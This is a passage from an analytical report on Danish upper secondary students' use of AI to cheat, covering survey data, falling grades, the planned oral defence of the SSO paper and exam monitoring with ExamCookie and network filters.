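That conclusion is only half right. The experiment does suggest that students were not hiding much when asked directly, but a lower estimate is no reason to think the true figure is higher. List experiments are imprecise, and with around 700 students in each half, chance could probably shift the estimate by about ten percentage points either way, which accounts for some of the gap. Some students may also have exaggerated when asked directly, since it is easy to admit to something that everyone is thought to do. Others may have copied a paragraph once in first year, which counts as "at least once" in the direct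 question, but not felt that the fourth statement described them.

How much cheating students report depends more on how they define it than on how honest they are. A student who thinks it is fine to copy a fifth of an essay from AI will do so and report no cheating, while a stricter student may report asking it for an outline. The exam rules count any use of AI as cheating, so nearly all of these students would be cheating if their homework were an exam. If the rules forbade only handing in unedited AI text, a small minority would be cheating often.

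Most students have probably used AI to cheat on homework, but a much smaller group relies on it. The 16% who had cheated ten times or more are a better guide to the size of that group than the two thirds in the headlines. The habit often starts earlier. Lauritsen (2026) reported in *Seks ud af ti elever i 9. klasse snyder med AI* that six in ten 9th-graders cheat with AI, according to a study by the children's charity Børns Vilkår.

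### Who uses AI most, and what worries them

Boys used AI somewhat more than girls, scoring 4.3 against 3.9 on EVA's ten-point index of overall use. EVA also built an index of "problematic" use, in which students hand tasks over to AI at the expense of their own learning. It covers having AI answer group tasks, summarise homework texts, explain how to solve specific tasks and write whole sections. Boys, hhx students and students with the lowest grades from 9th grade each scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than others on this index, after EVA controlled for other background factors. Ethnic background and parents' education made no significant difference.

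EVA takes this as a sign that AI could widen existing differences in learning. The concern is reasonable, but the gaps are small, and one item on the index is ambiguous, because a weak student who asks AI how to solve an equation may be avoiding the work or getting the help that a classmate gets from a parent.

Among students who used AI, 40% felt to at least some degree that it made them lazy, 31% that it made them dependent and 26% that it made it harder to concentrate on texts in depth. About a third (32%) were concerned that it could harm their learning in future, and girls were more concerned than boys. Fear of a false accusation seems to influence mostly students who do not use AI. Of the 100 students who never used it, 71% said that wanting to avoid being taken for a cheat was part of the reason.

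Nearly half of students (46%) also feared that their classmates' use of AI would make it harder for them to get good grades. To test this kind of pressure, EVA asked students to imagine an assignment and told them at random that none, about half or very many of their classmates would use ChatGPT for it. The share who leaned towards using it themselves was 21% in the first group, 32% in the second and 40% in the third. Students may act differently in a real situation, but because EVA assigned the groups at random, the difference in their answers is very likely due to what it told them.

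Enstrøm (2026), in *Hugo er centrum i en af AI-generationens største debatter*, described Hugo, an 18-year-old who had received a 12, the top grade, for words he had not written. He let AI do 90% of his work in some subjects and said he was afraid to stop.

In EVA's figures, students guessed on average that 66% of their class had cheated with AI, the same share that admitted doing so. This casts doubt on EVA's suggestion that students may be overestimating how much their classmates use AI, and that schools could reduce the pressure by correcting this. Students overestimated only if the lower figure from the list experiment is closer to the truth, and EVA did not accept that figure.

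The survey partly supports DGS on guidelines. Of the students, 39% found their school's guidelines on AI clear, 31% did not, and the rest were in between. That school year, 30% had received no teaching about AI and another 50% had received it less than once a month. Nearly two thirds wanted more.

### What teachers saw

When Heunicke promised an emergency package in June 2026, the public evidence of harm to learning was mostly testimony from teachers. Berlingske had interviewed 25 from across the country. According to Elmelund (2026), in *Gymnasielærere om årets studenter*, they agreed that AI had caused a marked drop in learning and weakened students' confidence. They also said that students used chatbot text to answer teachers' questions convincingly in lessons. An anonymous manager at a school in western Jutland, with more than 20 years' experience, feared a "deeply unfair" outcome in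 which students without skills would get better grades than those who had practised.

Twenty-five teachers are a tiny share of the profession, and those with strong views are probably more willing to talk to a newspaper. Teachers also compare this year's students with their memory of earlier ones. But they see how students work from week to week, which a questionnaire cannot capture, and their accounts are somewhat more credible because they all described the same change. The accounts are good evidence that AI has changed how students behave in class, but weaker evidence for how much less students learn and for AI being the main reason.

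### The fall in exam grades

The minister could also point to falling grades. Politiken's spot checks in June covered only some schools, but official national figures followed on 29 October. The average grade in written Danish at A level in stx had fallen from 6.8 in 2018 to 6.2 in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Resultater i skriftlig dansk tager nyt dyk i gymnasierne* (2026). Results across all the upper secondary programmes had also fallen, since 2025 and over the longer period. Heunicke said the figures worried him and that students risked learning less if they used AI to avoid writing and analysis. He added that the August package was only a first step, according to Politiken's *Karaktererne i skriftlig dansk falder for gymnasiernes første ai-årgang* (2026).

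Starting in 2018 makes the trend hard to interpret, because ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of the period. Older statistics help. The Danish education ministry published averages for 2010 to 2016 (Undervisningsministeriet, 2017) and results for 2019 and 2020 (Undervisningsministeriet, 2020). Its adviser on Danish reported the results for 2023 (Eriksen, 2024).

| Exam year | Average in written Danish A, stx |
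|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.0 |
| 2012 | 6.2 |
| 2014 | 6.4 |
| 2016 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 6.8 |
| 2020 | 6.7 |
| 2023 | 6.6 |
| 2026 | 6.2 |

These figures may not all count students in the same way, so a difference of 0.1 means little. But most of the fall came after 2023, which fits the AI explanation better than the ministry's own comparison does. Students who sat the exam in May 2023 had been able to use ChatGPT for only six months, while those who sat it in 2026 had been able to use it for all three years. A fall of 0.4 is equivalent to about 13% of students dropping from a 7 to a 4.

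On the other hand, the 2026 average is the same as in 2012 and higher than in 2010, when no student had a chatbot. Grades rose by 0.8 between 2010 and 2018, and students' writing is unlikely to have improved that much in eight years. Changes in grading standards and exam papers may explain part of that rise, and they could also explain part of the fall.

The new types of task that the ministry introduced in the Danish exam in 2020 are unlikely to have caused a drop that came years later, since the 2020 average was the same as in 2019. Examiners may also have become stricter. A research review published by Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet found that examiners can grade more harshly when they suspect AI, even without proof. That could lower the average even if students' abilities haven't changed, though it should matter less in a supervised exam than in a paper written at home.

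The pandemic is a more serious alternative explanation. Most of the 2026 graduates were about 12 or 13 when Danish schools first closed in 2020, and they may have missed some basic training in writing. There are also signs of a wider decline, as the international PISA study published in September 2026 showed Danish 15-year-olds doing worse in reading, mathematics and science. These pupils had not yet started upper secondary school, so whatever weakened their results began earlier. AI could have contributed to that too, since younger pupils also use it.

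Mathematics shows a similar pattern. The share of stx students with top grades in the written A-level exam fell from 40% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, according to *Alt for mange stx-elever dumper eksamen i skriftlig matematik*, an analysis by the business federation Dansk Industri. The timing is again consistent with an effect of AI, but two exam years are weak evidence of a trend, and one unusually hard paper can produce a large drop.

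A better test would compare exam grades with year marks. If students let AI write their homework and learn less as a result, their exam grades should fall while their year marks do not. The gap between the two would have to have grown clearly since 2023 to count as evidence against AI, because it existed long before ChatGPT. In written Danish, year marks were 0.7 above exam grades in 2010. In 2024, Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet told parliament that the gap in the upper secondary programmes was about 0.8.

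Falling grades are also a weak argument for monitoring exams. A chatbot can write a better essay than most 19-year-olds, so if many students were using AI undetected in written exams, the average should have gone up. The fall suggests that supervised exams still measure roughly what students can do alone. It is a much better reason to worry about homework, and so to have students write more at school, than to introduce new exam-monitoring software.

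AI has probably contributed to the fall, given the timing and what teachers and students report. The size of its contribution cannot be measured from national averages. Experiments in which some students learn with AI and others without it are better suited to measuring it.

A newer Danish study, by University of Southern Denmark professor Ane Qvortrup and colleagues, looks more directly at dependence on AI, using survey answers, interviews and logbooks from 6,000 students and 209 teachers. More than a third of the students found it hard to start a task without AI, according to Politiken's *Gymnasieelevers brug af kunstig intelligens er kortlagt* (2026). Qvortrup thinks the debate about cheating distracts from this larger problem. She may well be right, because a student can follow every rule on AI and still lose the habit of starting work without it. But many teenagers found it hard to start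 an essay before 2022, and without a comparable figure from then, it is unclear how many of these students would have struggled anyway.

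## Can an oral defence show whether a student wrote the paper?

An oral defence can show fairly well whether a student understands a paper, but it is a poor test of who wrote it, because a student can have a chatbot write an SSO and then spend weeks studying the result. The defence will probably still improve on the old exam, in which the examiners had only the text to assess. The size of the improvement depends on details that the ministry does not seem to have publicly settled by early December 2026.

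### How students write the SSO

At one school, the SSO process took ten weeks in 2026, the last year without an oral defence, according to the schedule from nghf.dk. Students wrote the paper itself in the final week.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 January | The school explains the SSO to students |
| 20 and 22 January | Students try out ideas on subject teachers in workshops |
| 3 February | Deadline for choosing one or two subjects, after which the school assigns supervisors |
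| 25 February and 2 March | Students spend two full days narrowing down a problem, with supervision |
| 20 March, 11:00 | Students receive their question and begin writing |
| 23 March | Writing and supervision at school |
| 25 March | Online supervision |
| 27 March, 11:00 | Deadline for handing in 10 to 15 pages |

The supervisor, normally the student's own teacher in the subject, writes the question after these conversations. Two students who choose the same area must get different questions, and each question must require work well beyond what the class has done. This makes it hard to buy a finished paper or reuse an old one, but it does little to stop a student from using a chatbot, which can draft an answer to a new question within minutes.

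Supervisors do see some of the work before the paper is finished. At NGHF, students had to write a work plan in their portfolio and get it approved before going home on the day they received their question, according to the school's slides for that day, *HF SSO* (2026). They shared the portfolio with their supervisors. According to Struer Gymnasium's guide, *Den større skriftlige opgave 2HF 2024* (2023), supervisors must also ask for short extracts or a detailed outline along the way. If the finished paper is quite different from the outline, the supervisor has a reason to ask questions.

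Until now, though, there was no set occasion to ask them. In EMU's *Større skriftlig opgave, hf* (2018), the national guidance on the SSO, the chapter on grading comes directly after the chapter on handing in the paper. The supervisor and an external examiner, who has usually never met the student, set the grade. It has a weight of 1.5 on the student's certificate.

The supervisor knows most about how the paper came about but has to be careful about using that knowledge, because Struer Gymnasium's guide requires the head to keep the roles of supervisor and assessor clearly apart. Supervisors also may not assess substantial parts of the answer while the student is still working on it. These rules protect students from a teacher who has made up their mind in advance.

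### What the defence adds

The ministry promised in August to work out the format with schools, but it does not appear to have published a length, a list of examiners or a rule on grading since then. No defence under the new requirement appears to have taken place. Undervisningsministeriet's *Oversigt over vigtige datoer i eksamensplanlægningen* (2026), an exam calendar dated 25 August, asked schools to report by 1 October which teachers could examine orally and which wanted to grade written exams or SSO papers. The SSO will therefore still have external examiners in 2026/27, as it did before the package.

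If schools follow roughly the same schedule as in 2026, most students will hand in their papers in March 2027 and defend them later that spring. According to the calendar, SSO examiners are also needed for the winter term, so some adults who take hf subject by subject could defend their papers before then, if the requirement covers them.

The SRP in stx is the best guide to the likely format. One school's rules, *SRP rammer og procedure* (2025), set a longer written part of 15 to 20 pages of 2,400 characters each. Supervision is similar, with extracts and outlines along the way and the same separation between supervising and assessing. After handing in the paper, the student sits an oral exam of about 30 minutes with the supervisor and an external examiner. The student first presents the main points and conclusions, then answers questions. The examiners give one grade for the paper and the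 oral exam together.

Schools have had good experience with this kind of exam, according to a study of grading that Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet published in 2025. EVA, the institute behind the student survey, carried out the study for the agency. EVA recommended considering the written and oral parts together and giving one grade for both, because examiners find it hard to grade the text accurately on its own.

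The exam order in Retsinformation also allows a grade for the conversation alone, which would remove most of the direct reward for handing in someone else's text. But the SSO is meant to test whether students can write a long academic paper, which such a grade would no longer measure. It would also be hard on students who write well but speak badly. The ministry will most likely choose a joint grade, as in the SRP.

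The SRP is a better guide to organising an oral defence than to catching AI use with one. EVA's account of good experience with it rests on the judgement of heads and teachers, not on a count of ghostwritten papers exposed by the exam. In 2025, Danske Gymnasier still saw a risk of AI cheating in the written part of the SRP, although every student had to defend their paper. The association wanted to test an arrangement in which students declare their use of AI and discuss it in the oral exam. There would have been less need for such a trial if the existing defence had dealt with the problem.

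### Why the text alone proves little

EVA's grading study includes a review of research on whether teachers can recognise AI text. In one study it covers, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written exam answers alongside those of psychology undergraduates at a British university. According to EVA, 94% of the AI answers went undetected, and on average they received higher grades than the students' answers.

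The Danish evidence comes from a linguistic study in which Blom, Holsting and Svendsen (2024) compared texts by ChatGPT with texts by university students of Danish. They found some features typical of ChatGPT's style, but a user could hide them with suitable instructions. Students could therefore use a chatbot unnoticed, while others risked suspicion for work they had done themselves.

An SSO supervisor should do better than the British markers because the supervisor has taught the student and followed the paper for weeks. EVA's interviews suggest that teachers rely on this familiarity. They look for generic phrasing and for a gap between the student's usual level and the structure, concepts or style of the paper. But such a gap can also appear because the student worked unusually hard, chose a subject they love, or got help from a parent with a university degree.

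Chatbots have also improved since these studies. One stx teacher of Danish told EVA that chatbots were not very good at writing essays in Danish, so students still had to know the genre to use the output. That was a reasonable observation at the time, but the need to know the genre is probably a much weaker safeguard now.

Software does not reliably show whether a student wrote a paper. The plagiarism check in Netprøver, the system students use to submit their papers, is designed to find text copied from elsewhere, and a chatbot usually produces new text. AI detectors analyse style instead. The agency advised against them in 2023 because of false accusations, though newer ones may well be more accurate. But even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest papers would flag 81 honest students if 8,100 of the 9,000 papers were honest. Each of them would be accused on the basis of a score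 that neither they nor their teacher could check.

Drafts and version history are better evidence because they show how a text developed. They aren't conclusive either, since a student can type in a chatbot's answer a paragraph at a time and revise it along the way.

### What examiners do when they suspect AI

Teachers read texts differently when they know that AI may have written some of them. Farazouli and colleagues (2023), whose study EVA also reviews, had university teachers grade undergraduate exam answers without knowing which came from students and which from ChatGPT. In focus groups afterwards, the researchers found that the teachers had become generally suspicious and had judged the answers more critically than usual. Some had taken students' language errors as signs of AI.

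Farazouli and colleagues' results suggest that suspicion alone does not help much, even though the British experiment may seem to call for more of it. Suspicion can make teachers harsher without making them more accurate, and some of the harm falls on honest students.

EVA heard about the same problem when it interviewed heads and groups of teachers at 12 Danish schools across stx, hhx, htx and hf. The teachers described a general mistrust of students and said they spent a lot of time and energy judging whether written work was the student's own. They knew this sometimes led them to suspect students who had worked independently. Some of the strongest students had begun putting deliberate mistakes in their papers to avoid a false accusation.

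In response, one hhx teacher of Danish and English had stopped grading work written at home and used tests in class instead. Another, who taught marketing, graded almost entirely on the process, because a text could be perfect even if the student understood nothing of it. Many teachers had students present their written work or answer questions about it, then gave one grade for the written and oral parts together. A manager at an hhx school said that teachers now always had to follow written work with something oral.

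EVA saw two promising options for written exams. One was an exam at school, part of which students take without aids. The other, like the expert group's product exam, was a paper that students may use AI to write and then defend orally. The examiners then only have to find out what the student understands. Under the ban that still applies to the SSO, they also have to consider whether the student broke the rules, which is much harder to establish in a conversation.

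These findings may not apply to other schools or to oral defences. EVA chose the 12 schools from a list of 22 that had already started projects on AI, and it states that they do not represent all schools. Their teachers probably have more practice than most at talking to students about AI. Nearly all of what they reported also came from ordinary teaching, where a teacher can ask again next week, while an examiner in a defence has only one conversation with the student.

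### Writing a paper and understanding it

Supporters of oral exams often confuse the claim that a defence shows who wrote the text with the claim that it shows who understands it. These claims are different, because a student can understand a text that someone else wrote or fail to understand their own.

| | The student explains the paper well | The student explains the paper badly |
|---|---|---|
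| The student wrote it | The examiners see an honest author | The examiners may suspect an honest author |
| A chatbot wrote it | The examiners see what looks like an honest author | The examiners have grounds for suspicion, and the grade should fall |

The defence works best against a student who had a chatbot write the paper and barely read it. Such a student may not be able to define the main concepts or say why the conclusion follows. Before August 2026, the same student could have received a high grade without having to do either.

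An oral defence may not expose a student who has studied the chatbot's paper. Suppose a student hands in an AI-written SSO on 27 March and defends it in mid-May. That leaves about seven weeks to learn 15 pages. The student can upload the paper to a chatbot, ask for the twenty most likely questions and practise the answers aloud. In Aalborg Universitet's *mineksamen.dk*, a presentation of an AI tool for rehearsing exams, students said they felt better prepared after practising with it. They were preparing legitimately, but the method would work just as well for a paper the student didn't write. The GL union has asked for preparation for oral exams to take place without AI, but nobody could enforce that at home for seven weeks.

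The defence has failed to reveal that this student did not write the paper. But a student who can explain a theory, justify the choice of method and respond to objections has learned a good part of what the SSO is supposed to teach. The student has not shown the ability to find the material, organise it and write it up, and these skills make up most of the exam's official aims. The result is much better than a grade for an unread text, but it is still unfair to classmates who did all the work.

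Some questions test authorship better than others. A student who has read the paper carefully can answer "What does this concept mean?" without having written it. Questions such as "Which source did you drop, and why?" or "Why did you depart from the plan your supervisor approved on the first day?" require a memory of doing the work. The portfolio makes these questions more useful because the examiners can compare the answers with it. A student who had a chatbot do the work would have to invent a process that fits the documents. That is possible, especially if the chatbot also wrote the outline, but it takes more effort and makes contradictions more likely.

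It would also help to hold the defence one week after the deadline instead of seven weeks after. Students who wrote their own papers would remember their choices better, and those who didn't would have less time to rehearse. Examiners would have to read faster, which may be why schools would resist the change. Supervisors could also ask students to write a short extract by hand on the Monday when they are at school anyway, to compare with the finished paper.

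Little research tests whether an oral defence can show who wrote a paper. EVA cites three studies in support of more oral assessment. Caviglia and colleagues (2021) argued for combining oral and written assessment in language subjects, before ChatGPT existed. Chiu (2023) surveyed and interviewed teachers and school leaders, and recommended that students should be able to explain orally what they had learned with AI. Mao and colleagues (2023) proposed oral exams as a way to assess critical thinking. As EVA describes them, all three argue for testing understanding. None measured how often examiners could correctly tell, by questioning students, which of them had written their own papers.

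The defence may help more by influencing students beforehand. A student who expects questions has a reason to write the paper themselves, or at least to know it well. Teachers who had used portfolio exams, where students answer questions about work from the whole course, told EVA that students took the work more seriously because they might have to stand by it later. An stx teacher who made students attach their chatbot instructions to their papers compared the effect to a panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. The teacher could not read everything, but thought the possibility of being checked was enough to stop students from copying text straight from the chatbot. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they are plausible, and a defence can deter students even if examiners are not especially good at detecting papers that students did not write.

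### Are oral exams fair?

Written exams replaced many oral ones partly because people thought them fairer. In *Pennan prompten och paragrafen*, Croneberg recalls that Schlyter, a nineteenth-century law professor at Lund in Sweden, argued for written exams because so much in an oral exam depended on memory, adjusting quickly and not getting discouraged. Chatbots have weakened the case for written papers, but these objections to oral exams are just as strong as before.

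The strongest Danish evidence on bias concerns written exams for younger pupils. Until 2016, the class teacher and an external examiner both graded the final written Danish exams in the *grundskole*. Parliament then left the grading to the external examiner alone. Jesper Fels Birkelund, a sociologist at the University of Copenhagen, compared pupils' exam grades with their year marks before and after the change. According to B.T.'s *Ny eksamensform mindsker sociale forskelle i karakterer* (2026), the gap in exam grades between pupils from advantaged and disadvantaged families fell by 15 to 20% in written composition. The gap in year marks did not change, so the pupils themselves had probably not become more equal. The change had no such effect in mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong.

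Birkelund suggests that teachers may have favoured the children of highly educated parents. The same kind of bias could occur in an SSO defence, because it resembles a Danish essay more than a mathematics paper and the supervisor, who knows the student, will probably help to grade it. The size of the effect may be quite different for older students in an oral exam, where even the external examiner can hear an accent and see whether the student seems confident.

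Removing the supervisor from the grading would reduce one source of bias, but it would also remove the person best placed to notice that a paper does not seem like the student's own work. The representatives of seven universities whom EVA interviewed saw this as an advantage of supervision, and thought that a supervisor's sense of a student's level could inform the final grade of a large paper. The anonymity that made the *grundskole* exam fairer would rule out using the personal knowledge that makes ghostwriting easier to spot. The supervisor could perhaps ask questions about the process while the external examiner has the final say on the grade, but Danish examiners normally decide the grade together.

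In the workshop slides *Fair og synlig bedømmelse*, Davidsen and Paulsen (2026) wrote that students also experience oral exams as subjective and opaque, since they rarely know what the examiners gave weight to. The two Aalborg University researchers gave no data for this. They propose using AI to produce transcripts and overviews of the concepts a student used, so that examiners have more to base their judgement on, while people still set the grade. Although this would bring AI into a measure against AI, it would be sensible to try.

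Nerves are a particular problem if examiners treat a poor explanation as a sign of cheating. TechRepublic warned that more oral exams could put pressure on students who understand their subject but struggle to speak about it. Danish students are used to oral exams, so the defence should frighten them less than it would students in a country where such exams are rare. It is unknown how many hf students would still do much worse aloud than on paper. A joint grade gives those students some protection because the paper still counts.

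A single conversation also tests only a small part of what a student knows. Depending on the examiner, the questions may cover the two pages the student understands best or a table the student never quite grasped. Longer exams and a shared plan for the questions would reduce the role of luck, but they would take more time.

### What would it cost, and how often would examiners be wrong?

The following two examples are illustrative. Apart from the 9,000 papers a year, the figures are assumptions.

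If each defence lasts 30 minutes, as in the SRP, and has two examiners, 9,000 defences take 9,000 examiner hours. At about 1,700 working hours a year, that is a little over five full-time teachers for the whole country. Reading the papers adds nothing, because the examiners had to do that under the old rules too, but travel and preparing questions would add some time.

The total is modest, but all of it falls in the busiest part of the school year. If two examiners can hold 12 defences in a day, the country needs 750 days of examining, or 1,500 days of teachers' time, within a few weeks. Cutting the defence to 20 minutes would save a third of the hours but leave very little time for questions about the process after the student presents the paper.

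As a second example, suppose that 10% of students submitted papers written by a chatbot, and that after the defence the examiners rightly suspect 80% of these students and wrongly suspect 5% of the rest.

| | Examiners suspect the student | Examiners do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote the paper | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| The student wrote the paper | 405 | 7,695 | 8,100 |
| Total | 1,125 | 7,875 | 9,000 |

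The examiners are right about 720 of the 1,125 students they suspect, or 64%. The other 405 did nothing wrong. The examiners wrongly suspect only one honest student in twenty, but there are nine times as many honest students as dishonest ones.

The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If examiners suspected only 1% of honest students, 90% of their suspicions would be right. If ghostwriters rehearsed so well that examiners caught 40% of them rather than 80%, the figure would drop to 47%. It would also fall below half if the defence deterred enough students to cut ghostwriting from 10% to 5%, with the examiners as accurate as before. Examiners therefore have reason to become more careful over time if the defence deters ghostwriting, because each remaining suspicion is less likely to be right.

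The example also simplifies what "wrote" means, since many students mix a chatbot's sentences with their own. An oral defence might reveal that a student knows nothing about the paper, but it almost certainly wouldn't reveal that a chatbot improved one paragraph.

### A grade is not a verdict

The examiners give a grade at the end of the defence, and they can lower it if the student could not explain the paper. They don't need to know why, or prove that the student used AI, which is probably the greatest practical strength of the new exam.

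The head still handles cheating as a separate matter, and nghf.dk told its students that a confirmed suspicion cancels any grade they have received. A student's answers in the defence can help the head decide, particularly if the student contradicts the portfolio or admits to using a chatbot. Stumbling over a difficult question should not be enough to confirm cheating. Otherwise the 405 honest students in the example would risk a penalty on top of a disappointing grade.

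Some students may make the examiners' decision easy by having nothing to say. *»I kan bare give mig minus tre,« sagde eleven* (Enstrøm, 2026), an article about the coming emergency package, takes its headline from a student who told the examiners that they could just give a -3. The external examiner agreed that they had better do so. This is a single anecdote and doesn't show how common such cases are.

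Cases are harder when the two examiners disagree. Under Undervisningsministeriet's *Information til den eksamensansvarlige om afvikling af mundtlige prøver* (2026), examiners who cannot agree on a grade in an oral exam take the average. If it falls exactly halfway between two grades, they round up only if the external examiner gave the higher one. Suppose the supervisor doubts that the student wrote the paper and wants to give 02, while the external examiner is satisfied and wants to give 7. The average is 4.5, so the student gets a 4. The examiners may tell the student the final grade but not that they disagreed. The suspicion would then have lowered the student's grade, although nobody had voiced it, investigated it or given the student a chance to answer it. To avoid this, examiners need to grade what they read and heard, and report any suspicion separately to the head.

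Complaints will become more complicated too. Under Undervisningsministeriet's *Vejledning om ombedømmelser og omprøver* (2024), a school could respond to a complaint about an SSO grade by having at least two new external assessors reassess the paper. New assessors cannot reassess an oral defence that nobody recorded. For retaken exams, Undervisningsministeriet's *Vejledning om ombedømmelser og omprøver ved gymnasiale prøver* (2026) requires new examiners, and the new grade replaces the old one, even if it is lower. A student who felt that nerves had ruined the first defence would therefore have to risk a lower grade in a second one. The 2026 guidance, issued in May, still offers SSO students a new assessment of the paper, so the ministry will have to decide how to handle complaints about the defence before the first large round in spring 2027.

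## How are screens monitored and networks filtered during exams?

Danish upper secondary schools name ExamCookie in their notices as the monitoring program, a commercial product that students install on their own laptops. Together, ExamCookie and a network filter make it much harder to use a chatbot on the exam computer, but they do little to stop students from using their phones. Nobody seems to have measured how much cheating they prevent.

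### What ExamCookie records

According to Gefion Gymnasium's *Orientering om behandling af dine personoplysninger i ExamCookie* (2026), a Copenhagen school's notice to its students, the program collects six kinds of data during an exam:

- screenshots, taken at random intervals of 30 to 120 seconds, when at least 5% of the screen changes and when the student opens a program
- text and images that the student copies in Microsoft Office
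- the program in the front window
- the web address open in the browser
- a list of everything running on the computer, including in the background
- network connections, which show whether the computer has been on a network other than the school's

Students download the program when the exam begins, and it closes and removes itself when the time is up. According to ExamCookie's guide for students (2026), recording starts only at the time the school has set, and the program cannot collect anything before or after the exam. A green icon tells the student that recording is on. If the internet connection drops, the program stays active and sends its files later.

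ExamCookie keeps evidence of what happens on a student's computer during an exam, but it does not stop the student from opening other programs, including chatbots. Bluebook, the College Board's program for the SAT college entrance exam in the United States, does prevent students from opening other programs or windows, according to The Korea Times' *US locks computers, China deploys AI cameras as countries battle exam cheating* (2026).

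The school decides who may see the recordings. ExamCookie has separate access levels for invigilators, teachers and "superusers", and at Gefion, staff responsible for exams and IT have access. If the random intervals average 75 seconds, the timer alone produces 240 screenshots per student in a five-hour exam, or 6,000 for a room of 25. Staff could not look at them all, so the program sorts the data after the exam and can pick out contact with the outside world or the use of forbidden aids.

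Staff may also check students they don't suspect of cheating. The company lists spot checks among the program's purposes, and a note by Undervisningsministeriet (2019) had already described monitoring as a way to look for cheating without prior suspicion, to supplement ordinary invigilation.

Gefion keeps the data for 30 days, or up to three months in special cases such as suspected cheating or a complaint. The company's guide leaves the exact period to each school's contract, normally with a maximum of three months, but allows longer storage while a case is open. The periods used to be longer. In a model notice for schools, Undervisningsministeriet (2019) set the deadline for deleting monitoring data at four months after grading.

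### What happens after a suspicion?

The head of the school has to decide what a recording means, as with other suspected cheating. In a 2023 letter to students, the agency Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet explained that the head can call a student in for a conversation and may conclude from strong indications that the student cheated, even without a confession.

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer next to the exam paper is very strong evidence of cheating, but the name of an AI assistant in the list of background programs proves very little, since such assistants can start automatically with the computer. Gefion advises students to close programs they don't need and restart the computer shortly before the exam, which should prevent some of these false alarms.

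Without a recording, heads often have no evidence that a pupil cheated. The teachers' magazine Folkeskolen asked schools for younger pupils about their exams in summer 2026, and 203 replied. At 25 of them, the head had expelled at least one pupil from an exam for using AI, according to B.T.'s *Flere folkeskoleelever bortvist fra eksamen for AI-snyd* (2026). Several heads said they could prove cheating only by catching a pupil in the act or getting a confession, so they had dropped other suspicions. A log of visited web addresses would probably have settled some of those cases.

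Monitoring could also have cleared some of the pupils. According to a news summary by Skolporten, the chair of Danske Gymnasier made this argument in 2019, when monitoring was still new. The argument is stronger now because a fluent essay can be enough to make an examiner suspicious. ExamCookie lets students log in after the exam and see what it recorded about them. But a school that deletes everything after 30 days can't check the records if an examiner becomes suspicious of an essay five weeks after the exam, and an honest student then loses the best available defence.

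### How network filters work

A filter can decide in two ways which connections to let through.

With a *blocklist*, the school can block specific sites, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and leave the rest of the web open. The list is never complete, because new chatbots keep appearing and many ordinary services now include one. A filter usually detects which site a computer contacts but not what the student does there. If a permitted site adds an AI function, the school may have to choose between blocking the whole site and allowing the function.

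An *allowlist* blocks every site except those on the list. This suits a written exam, where students need only a few addresses, such as the system for handing in the paper and any online course material that the rules allow. It also blocks new chatbots from the day they appear. However, somebody has to find every permitted address beforehand, including the less obvious ones that a login page or a digital textbook relies on. If one is missing, a student can lose access to a permitted aid during the exam.

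An allowlist would be inconvenient in ordinary lessons, where a teacher may want students to read a news article published that morning. Schools that filter internet access during lessons will mostly have to use blocklists and accept that more prohibited sites will get through.

The reports on the August package include no separate reason for filtering lessons, but Heunicke's general argument also applies to them. According to Politiken, he told the news agency Ritzau that students who misuse AI miss out on learning, immersion and the ability to think independently. They can miss out on these in a lesson as easily as at home.

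The ministry was also considering filtering before Heunicke took office, but for a different reason. Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Orientering om ændringsforslag til finanslovsforslaget for 2026* (2025), a November letter to schools about the coming year's budget, describes funding for a well-being package that included filtering irrelevant websites at all schools and youth education institutions. A filter meant to keep games and social media out of lessons can also block chatbots if a few entries are added to its list. That may be why the ministry could include lessons at such short notice.

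Filtering the network during lessons can also block more than it needs to. The ban on AI in an exam is the same for everyone in the room, but during lessons one teacher may want students to criticise a chatbot's answer while another wants them to write without help. Unless the school can set the filter separately for each class, one of those teachers has to change their plans.

### What the tools miss

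A school's filter works only on the school's own network, and monitoring software covers only the computer it runs on. Using both helps somewhat, because ExamCookie can record that a laptop has left the school's network, which the filter cannot prevent. Neither tool detects a second device, a note on paper or a whispered answer, so schools still need people walking between the desks.

British figures suggest that this gap is large. The exam regulator Ofqual recorded 2,225 cases involving phones or other smart devices in one summer's secondary school exams, or 44.3% of all student malpractice cases, according to The Korea Times. British students write many of their exams by hand, so phones probably make up a larger share of cases than they would in Denmark. But when schools make it harder to cheat on laptops, some students may well switch to phones.

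Students can also bypass the exam software itself. In March 2026, the College Board discovered that a commercial program could get round Bluebook's restrictions and show students answers from a chatbot. At least four students had used it on the SAT. The College Board changed its code and sued the developer, who quickly released a new version. Danish schools have some protection, though it isn't very reassuring, because their exams are a smaller market for such products.

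The evidence that monitoring works is mostly the opinion of people who use it. In its *Risikovurdering ved anvendelse af ExamCookie*, Rysensteen Gymnasium calls monitoring the only sure way to register cheating. The school has used ExamCookie in all written exams and mock exams since February 2024. In 2023 Rasmussen reported in the magazine Gymnasieskolen that ExamCookie made it very hard to cheat in written exams and that schools were happy with it. These judgements are believable for cheating on the laptop, but a school that catches nobody cannot tell whether its students are honest or cheating with something else.

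Undervisningsministeriet's *Undersøgelse om snyd* (2019) provides a baseline. In that survey, 10.5% of upper secondary students said they had broken the rules in a written or oral exam in 2017/18. The question covered small and unintentional breaches as well as serious ones, and two thirds of these students had broken the rules in only one exam. A new survey with the same question could show whether the figure has changed, but it would not separate the effect of monitoring from that of chatbots.

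Researchers could test whether monitoring reduces cheating by comparing how exam grades changed at schools that adopted ExamCookie early and at schools that waited. In 2023 a minority of schools used it, and others were planning to start. If many students had been getting undetected help on their laptops, grades should have dipped slightly when their schools began monitoring. Grades are a better measure than the number of students caught, which can rise when a school gets better at detecting cheating and fall when students stop trying to cheat. Once every school monitors its exams, researchers will be able to make this comparison only with old data.

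### The ministry's own program

Heunicke's measure is the second attempt at monitoring in all upper secondary schools. In early 2019 the ministry was preparing to introduce its own program, *Den Digitale Prøvevagt* ("the Digital Exam Invigilator"), which every school was supposed to use.

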